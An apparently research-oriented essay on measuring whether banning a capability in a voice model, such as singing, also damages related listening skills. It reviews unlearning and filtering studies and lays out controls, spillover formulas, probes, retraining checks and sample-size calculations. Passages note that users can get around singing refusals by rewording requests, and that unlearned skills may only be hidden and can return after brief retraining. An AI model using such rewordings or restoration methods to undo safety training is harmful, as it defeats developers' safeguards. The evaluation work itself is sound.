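SPAR is designed to separate harmful content from ordinary language. It uses a frozen reference model to find the strongest patterns of activity for each forget example, on the assumption that these encode general sentence structure. It filters those patterns out before calculating the forget loss, so that unlearning does not penalise them. It also trains the model to produce the ordinary words in the same examples, with the content words masked and the picture replaced by a blank image.

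SPAR worked very well on LLaVA-1.5 but failed badly on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the rate of harmful answers rose from 17% to 80.33%. The model still responded well to similar harmless requests, so a developer who tested only those would have considered the repair a success. You et al. suggest that Qwen's internal activity has too few dimensions to separate structure from content reliably. They also suspect that SPAR misclassified Qwen's existing refusals as general language patterns and interfered with them.

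### The distorted bodies in Stable Diffusion 3

The best-known public complaint that a safety measure damaged a related skill concerns Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator that Stability AI released in June 2024. The model often drew people with mangled hands or twisted bodies, and many users blamed the removal of nude images from its training data. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, the company had written that it filtered out sexually explicit images before training. The reporter could not confirm that this caused the problem, and Stability AI did not respond.

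In its *License Update* the following month, Stability AI attributed the failures mainly to body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set". It did not mention nudity or say why those poses were rare, so its explanation is compatible with the users' theory but does not confirm it.

An earlier version provides somewhat better evidence. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI said that its adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the training data for version 2.0. Version 2.1 drew bodies and hands better after the company loosened the filter, but the company had also added data and trained the model longer, so the filter's contribution is unknown. By October 2024 the company had replaced Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which it said in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* "didn't fully meet our standards".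 As PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) noted, the company announced the new model with a picture of a woman lying on grass, because the old one had notoriously failed to draw that subject.

If the filter was responsible, the models never properly learned the skill, as could happen to a voice model trained without music. None of these cases involves a model unlearning a skill it already had.

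### What carries over to sound

Removing one voice or one copyrighted song resembles removing one face, and the image results suggest that the model's handling of similar voices or songs would degrade most. Removing singing altogether is a broader change because it involves pitch, which speech melody, musical notes and emotional tone all depend on. If the removal disturbed the model's general representation of pitch, it could damage skills that seem to have little to do with singing, but those skills could survive if it disturbed only the part that produces sustained notes. Nobody has measured how much the representations of singing and hearing notes overlap in a voice model.

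Nobody appears to have run the most relevant image experiment, which would remove a model's ability to draw horses and then test whether it still recognises them. Chen and colleagues tested recognition after removing it, and Wang and colleagues did the same for drawing. The separation between pictures and text in GEMMU shows that damaging one use of a concept need not damage another, but both of those uses involve answering questions.

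Refusal training only has to teach a model to recognise a request for singing and decline it. Deletion is harsher, mainly because it has to make singing fail even when the user avoids the word, for instance by asking the model to read a sentence and hold each syllable at a given pitch. Blocking all such requests means changing whatever lets the model control pitch, which a permitted skill may also use.

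Refusal training can also have side effects, but it does not require removing the underlying skill. A developer who only wants to stop a voice model from singing has little reason to remove the ability unless users can easily get around the refusals and an output filter cannot catch the singing.

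## How to test whether a ban damaged a listening skill

Anyone with the weights of a voice model that can sing could run the missing experiment by training the model not to sing and testing its listening skills before and after. Developers of closed models could do it too, since they keep earlier copies. OpenAI, for instance, tested GPT-Live before its safety training. The main difficulty is ruling out other explanations for a change in the scores.

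### Four versions of one model

The starting model must sing on request and hear notes well enough for a test to detect a decline. It should also use the same network to interpret and produce sound, because a ban trained into a separate speaking module could not affect written answers. If no open model meets these conditions, researchers could first teach one to sing. *Adapting Speech Language Model to Singing Voice Synthesis* (2025) describes this kind of adaptation. But Chew and colleagues found that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than older knowledge. The same may be true of singing, so finding no damage in such a model would be less reassuring.

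The researchers would then train four versions of the model with the same number of examples. The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

| Version | Refusals | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Singing ban | 2,000, to requests to sing | 8,000 on general subjects |
| Singing ban with near-misses | The same 2,000 | 4,000 about music and voices, 4,000 on general subjects |
| Unrelated ban | 2,000, to requests for recipes | 8,000 on general subjects |
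| Harmless fine-tuning | None | 10,000 on general subjects |

The harmless version shows how much the scores move after any further training. The change can be large, as when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni to say when words occur lowered its music score by four points. The recipe ban shows the effect of learning to refuse something. Only damage that appears with the singing ban and not with the recipe ban can be attributed to banning singing in particular. For a fair comparison, both bans should use the same refusal wording and similar amounts of audio. If the requests to sing come with recordings of songs, the requests for recipes could come with recordings of kitchens.

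In the version with near-misses, the questions about music also train the model to listen. Yosha and colleagues, for example, raised Qwen2-Audio's score on sentence stress by 33 points by fine-tuning it on that task. The near-misses should therefore leave out some of the skills in the final test. If they cover tuning and instruments but not spoken questions, a good score on spoken questions cannot come from direct practice.

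Bans can differ in strength even after equal training. When Chew and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of the training steps) fivefold for two unlearning methods, the worse method became the better one. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing models at the earliest point in training where each meets the same limits on forgetting and general damage. For each ban, researchers could test the first saved copy of the model that refuses 95% of new banned requests. The harmless version has nothing to refuse, so they could test it after the same number of steps as the singing ban took.

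Researchers should also test copies of the model saved later in training, because a skill can disappear and come back. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a language model facts about invented people and then fine-tuned it only on new people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered without more training on those facts, and then slowly declined. The collapse occurred when the new answers came from a limited part of the vocabulary, which shifted the model's representations of old facts in the same direction. Subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse. Training a model to refuse also concentrates its answers on a few phrases, so a ban might cause a similar collapse early in training. However, the study tested recall of facts, and listening skills may behave differently.

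### Near and far tests

The near tests should cover the related skills that a singing ban seems most likely to damage. Testers could ask the model which of two notes is higher, whether two melodies are the same, whether a speaker is asking a question, and which word in a sentence is stressed. *PitchBench* could supply the questions about notes, and its software can generate recordings that were not in the training data. The far tests should cover transcription and general knowledge, which depend much less on pitch.

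The prosody questions must be impossible to answer from the words alone. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) describe a way to check this in *Beyond the Transcript*. They replaced each recording with a synthetic reading of its transcript, which kept the words but not the original delivery. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model relied on the original delivery.

On 12 tasks about patterns within a recording, such as stress and intonation, 19 open models averaged 33.5% with the original recordings and only 3.1 points less with synthetic readings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4% with the originals and 26.4 points less with the synthetic readings. A typical open model could therefore lose all its ability to hear these patterns while its score fell by only about three points. Researchers should use tasks on which the model, before the ban, scores much higher with the original recording than with the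 synthetic reading.

Spillover can then be defined as the change in near skills minus the change in far skills. If N is accuracy on the near tests, F is accuracy on the far tests, v is one of the four versions and 0 is the original model, then

spillover of v = (Nᵥ − N₀) − (Fᵥ − F₀).

Subtracting the far change removes general effects of training, such as badly formatted answers. The researchers would then compare the singing ban's spillover with that of the control versions. The results in this table are invented.

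| Version | Near accuracy | Far accuracy | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 80% | – |
| Singing ban | 51% | 78% | −7 points |
| Singing ban with near-misses | 58% | 79% | −1 point |
| Unrelated ban | 57% | 78% | −1 point |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 59% | 79% | 0 points |

Near accuracy fell by nine points after the singing ban. Two of those points match a general decline, which leaves seven. The unrelated ban had a spillover of −1 point, so the estimated effect of banning singing in particular is a loss of six points, all of which the near-misses prevented.

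When researchers compare two versions, they subtract the original model's scores from both, so those scores cancel out. They still need the scores to confirm that the original model had the skill. They should also avoid near tests on which the original model scores barely above chance.

### Separating refusals from errors

The calculation goes wrong if it treats every refusal as an error. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its raw score is

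raw score = (1 − r) × a.

Suppose the model is right on 60% of the questions it answers, both before and after the ban, but its refusal rate rises from 2% to 50%. Its raw score drops from 58.8% to 30%. The spillover formula would show a loss of almost 29 points, even though accuracy on the answered questions did not change.

Researchers should report the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately. The accuracy figure could still overstate the model's skill, because the model may refuse the questions it would have got wrong. Treating the answered questions as representative means assuming that the missing answers are missing at random. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that researchers in many fields commonly make some version of this assumption.

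Without it, the data give only a range. If the model would have got every refused question wrong, its true accuracy after the ban is 30%. If it would have got them all right, its true accuracy is 80%:

(1 − r)a ≤ true accuracy ≤ (1 − r)a + r.

This approach goes back to the economist Charles Manski. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, the range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, which here is 50 points. Asking more questions would not narrow it, because the model would refuse about half of those too. Before the ban, the range was 58.8% to 60.8%, so the ban could have lowered true accuracy by as much as 30.8 points or raised it by as much as 21.2.

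The range is narrower for questions with two possible answers. A model that could not hear the difference on any refused question would still guess about half of them correctly, which raises the lower limit from 30% to 55%. This assumes the model does not systematically choose the wrong answer.

The best way to narrow the range is to get more answers. The tester can reword the question or tell the model that it may discuss music. With open weights, the tester can also compare the probabilities of the permitted answers. If the model is asked which note is higher and is more likely to say "second" than "first", then "second" counts as its answer, even if an apology is more probable than either.

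### Checking the checks on known cases

If near accuracy is still low after accounting for refusals, the model may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but fail to use it. Kaleem tested several ways to distinguish these two cases on models for which the correct conclusion was known.

Kaleem taught two small text models the birth cities of invented people and created three kinds of reference model. The first had been taught the cities, the second had not, and the third had been taught them and then trained to stop giving them while its lower layers were frozen. The frozen layers still processed the names exactly as before, so the facts must have been hidden rather than lost.

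Accuracy could not distinguish the models with hidden facts from the models that had never learned them. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, it scored 0.51 to 0.58. Probes, relearning speed, and predictions read from the middle layers all did better, scoring 0.65 to 1.00.

A similar reference would help with the singing experiment. Researchers could train a copy of the voice model to stop answering questions about notes, while freezing the audio encoder and the lower layers of the main network to preserve its ability to hear them. If a check classified the skill as lost in that copy, researchers could not trust the check on the singing ban. A model that never learned to hear notes would be harder to produce, because researchers would have to repeat its initial training without music.

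### Answer options

Giving a model a list of possible answers can reveal a skill that an open question misses, as it may have done for Gemini 3.1 Pro on *PitchBench*, but some of the improvement may come from lucky guesses. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among five options, a score of 60% means it knew about half the answers, since (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

The original model should therefore get the same answer options. Suppose the options raise its score from 60% to 70% and the score of the version with the ban from 50% to 69%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to one, so most of the original gap probably came from how the version with the ban expressed its answers. If both scores rise by ten points, the options have made the test easier, but the gap remains unexplained.

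Listing options can also make a model look worse than it is, as happened when Chew and colleagues trained an image model to say "I don't know". Testing the model both with and without listed options would catch this.

Very low scores can also be evidence that a model still has the skill. In Kaleem's experiments, a small model that had never learned the cities typically gave the right one a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Two models with hidden facts gave it less than 1 in a trillion. They had learned to avoid the right answer, which we would not expect from a model that had never learned it. The effect may be weaker for a singing ban, which does not directly penalise correct answers about notes, but a model that scores far below 50% on two-note questions can probably tell the notes apart.

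### Probes at successive layers

A probe can show where information about pitch becomes hard to recover. Ryu and Yanaka placed probes on the audio representations just before the main network and in its last layer, and at the position where the model predicts its answer. If a ban lowers a probe's accuracy only at the answer position, the model still processes the pitch but no longer carries it through to the answer. Lower accuracy before the main network would point to damage in the encoder.

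Probes often succeed where models without any known ban fail, so a successful probe does not show that a ban hid the skill. In the study by Peng and colleagues, a probe on an early layer of Google's Gemma-4 12B identified the higher-pitched of two speech segments 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the figures were 88.0% and 54.3%. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) also found that information about sounds remained readable inside three other voice models when they answered incorrectly. The useful comparison is therefore between probes on the banned version and probes on the original, rather than between a probe and the model's answers.

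A failed probe also doesn't prove that the skill is lost. Kaleem applied two common unlearning methods to the models that had learned the cities. In one of the small models, both methods lowered the probes' accuracy to about the level of a never-taught model. Yet the unlearned versions relearned the cities much faster than a never-taught model learned them, so they had retained something useful that the probes could not detect.

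If recordings of the same piano note appear in both training and testing, a probe can succeed by recognising that note. Kaleem avoided the equivalent problem by testing each probe only on people who were not in its training data. Pitch probes could be tested on new instruments and voices.

Researchers should also train new probes for each version of the model and test the original model's probes on it. Palit and colleagues' results show why. If a ban shifts all the representations of notes in one direction, an old probe could fail even though the differences between notes are intact and a new probe could still detect them.

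### Brief retraining

If a skill is only hidden, a little training may bring it back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, then trained it on another 20,000. Within 150 steps of the second training, accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then retrained the model on half of the original group and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when they retrained the model after it had finished training on the new people.

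If retraining a model on some people's birthdays also restores its recall of others, that is strong evidence that the model still had the facts, because learning one person's birthday does not reveal another's. Practice on some notes, however, can improve a model's hearing of others, so testing it on notes left out of the retraining does not rule out new learning. Peng and colleagues, who were not reversing a ban, retrained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a wide range of listening tasks and raised its score on patterns such as stress and intonation from 34.0% to 78.4%. If a version trained with a ban improved that much, it might only have learned something the original model had never learned.

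Keeping the retraining short reduces this problem. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that 50 to 100 examples, seen one to three times, are often enough to restore a skill that was only hidden. But a fast recovery does not prove that the skill survived. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without teaching them how to respond to check. When they added that training later, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the data a new model needed, or up to 7.5% counting a warm-up on other positions, because they had already learned much of what they needed from the rest of the game.

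Marosi and Antal also taught the models an artificial rule with scrambled answers, which was as hard for a new model to learn as the real rule. The partly trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the artificial rule as the real one. Researchers could run the same test on pitch by comparing how much data a model needs to learn scrambled note names and real ones. The difference would show how much the model's existing knowledge helps it learn the real names. It would not show that the ban had spared the skill, because the chess models learned the real rule with less data even though they had never been trained on it before.

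The original model and the control versions should get the same retraining. Suppose the original improves from 60% to 72% on the near tests, while the banned version improves from 51% to 71%. Both models learned something from the retraining, but the gap between them shrank from nine points to one, which suggests that the banned version had lost little. If it had reached only 63%, the gap would still be nine points. More retraining might close that gap, so researchers should report the full learning curves.

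A cleaner test would first retrain the banned version on questions about other sounds, such as whether a dog is barking. Zheng and colleagues found that training on an unrelated task could sometimes restore a forgotten one. If the model's accuracy on notes recovered, the model could not have learned the answers from the retraining. If accuracy did not recover, the result would be less informative, because the model might keep refusing questions about music until it was retrained on some.

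Recovery can also depend on which weights the retraining updates, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found in small networks trained to suppress one output. If retraining only the last layer restores the skill, the earlier layers must still have encoded the pitch.

### How many questions are enough

With too few questions, a real loss could look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

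N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530 questions.

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much scores vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The calculation assumes each version gets a separate, random set of questions.

The test needs fewer questions if every version answers the same ones, because a question that is easy for one version tends to be easy for the others. If the correlation between two versions' results is ρ, the second bracket shrinks by 2ρ√(0.24 × 0.2475). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the requirement to about 765 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that 40 comparisons between language models typically needed 2.15 times as many questions when the analysis ignored this pairing. Versions of a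 single model may agree even more often than different models do.

Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut, which is to take the number of questions that several standard calculators give for separate samples and multiply it by 1 − ρ to adjust for pairing. In one example, this gave 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028.

Measuring spillover takes more questions than measuring a single score, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of the near and far tests. If accuracy on both is about 60%, detecting a five-point difference in spillover between two versions takes about 3,040 near questions and as many far ones. If the versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,520 of each would be enough. If the analysis uses only answered questions and the model refuses half, these numbers must double.

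Several other problems can make a test less precise than its number of questions suggests:

- **Shared recordings.** Ten questions about one song provide less information than ten questions about ten songs. If results on questions about the same recording have a correlation of 0.1, a test with ten questions per recording needs 1.9 times as many questions. Ignoring such groups can lead to false confidence. In Kotawala's analysis of a leaderboard, four of nine differences between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably, and allowing for groups of questions raised this to six.
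- **Many comparisons.** The original model and its four versions form ten pairs, and testing all of them makes a false alarm more likely. If researchers choose three comparisons in advance and divide the 5% significance level among them, the requirement rises from 1,530 to about 2,040. They could also analyse all five models together, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes.
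- **Differences between training runs.** More questions give a better measurement of one trained model, but another run of the same training could turn out differently. In Kaleem's experiments, two of three runs of one method met the limits on forgetting and damage, while the third did not. Each version therefore needs several runs.

When the number of questions is fixed, researchers can reverse the calculation to find the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this before deciding whether a test is worth running. With two separate samples of 42 recordings each, the number in several of *PitchBench*'s comparisons, a test could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 points or more.

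### Predicting damage before training

Researchers cannot test every listening skill this thoroughly, so it would help to know which are most at risk. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, June 2026) tried to predict the side effects of unlearning from the data alone. It sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and assembled 100 sets of 50 passages to remove from two text models, using three unlearning methods. It measured the damage at three distances from the removed text.

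The main measure was perplexity, which rises when a model assigns lower probability to the actual words of a text. For one model and method, the evaluation also included multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent.

| Passages tested | Perplexity multiplied by | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The removed passages | 4.97 | 9.3 points |
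| Other passages on the same subject | 3.49 | 3.6 points |
| Passages on other subjects | 2.31 | 2.9 points |

Damage decreased with distance for both models and all three methods, but it did not disappear. The spillover formula can miss harm common to near and far skills because it measures only the difference between their changes. Here the near loss is 3.6 points and the far loss is 2.9, so the spillover is only −0.7, although the unlearning harmed both. A singing ban that damaged pitch hearing and transcription equally would have a spillover of zero. Researchers should always report the near and far changes alongside the difference.

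Su and colleagues calculated 80 features of each pair of text sets, one to be removed and one to be tested, and trained three kinds of statistical model to predict how much of the damage would spread from the first to the second. The most useful features compared the two sets, especially the distance between their average embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Damage was smaller when this distance was greater. Relative length and variety of vocabulary also helped predict the damage.

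The predictions were good but uneven. When Su and colleagues left out one subject at a time, the best statistical model for each combination of language model and unlearning method explained 53% to 87% of the variation in damage. On a final subject they kept aside, the best statistical models explained 58% to 89%. But a developer would not know in advance which statistical model would be best, and in one case the three explained 26%, 50% and 75%.

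It is less clear how well the predictions rank the risks, and a developer would need a good ranking to choose tests. Su and colleagues report rank correlations as high as 0.93 between predicted and actual damage for gradient ascent, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But in a separate comparison on Llama, the correlations for the three methods were only 0.54 to 0.59, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure. In the same comparison, features based only on average embeddings gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.60, so the simple distance accounted for much of the predictive accuracy.

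A developer planning a singing ban could try an approach like *PreUnlearn*'s and measure how close the banned requests are to the questions in each listening test. The comparison should include embeddings of the recordings, because text embeddings alone would probably miss skills such as recognising a spoken question, which may rely on pitch as singing does but shares few words with the banned requests. *PreUnlearn* covers only text and unlearning, so its accuracy may not carry over to sound or to trained refusals. Its approach is better suited to choosing which skills to test first than to deciding which to skip.

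### What different results would mean

The table shows the results that would support each conclusion. "Original" means the model before the ban, tested or retrained in the same way.

| Measurement | Hidden skill | Lost skill | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw near score | Lower than the original's | Lower than the original's | Close to the original's |
| Accuracy when the model has to answer | Usually close to the original's | Well below the original's, in every format | Close to the original's |
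| New probes | Usually as accurate as on the original | Usually less accurate | As accurate as on the original |
| Retraining on other sounds | May restore the skill | Does not restore it | Makes no special difference |
| Brief retraining on pitch | Quickly closes the gap with the original | Leaves a gap | No gap to close |

The best evidence that the ban hid the skill rather than damaging it would be correct answers once the model can no longer refuse. It would also be convincing if the skill returned after training on unrelated sounds, because that training could not have taught the model to hear notes. A successful probe alone would be weaker evidence, since the original model may also encode pitch information that it does not use.

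It is harder to show that a skill is lost, because another prompt or more retraining might still bring it back. The evidence would be strong if the banned version did worse than the original in every answer format and still did worse after equal retraining, while the recipe ban caused no such loss. If probes suggested that the skill was gone but the model relearned it unusually fast, as happened in Kaleem's experiments, it would be right to conclude that some trace of it remained.

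The control versions would help identify the cause. If the recipe ban lowered pitch scores as much as the singing ban did, the problem would be refusal training in general. If harmless fine-tuning also lowered pitch scores, the developer should change the training method before blaming any ban. If only the singing ban without near-misses lowered the scores, the developer could probably prevent this by adding permitted questions about music to the training data.

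A small or statistically insignificant difference would not show that a ban had no effect. With 1,530 separate questions per version and an observed difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. That would rule out a five-point loss in that pair of trained models but not a two-point one. Researchers should decide before the experiment how large a loss would matter to a music student or a language learner, and use enough questions and training runs to rule it out.
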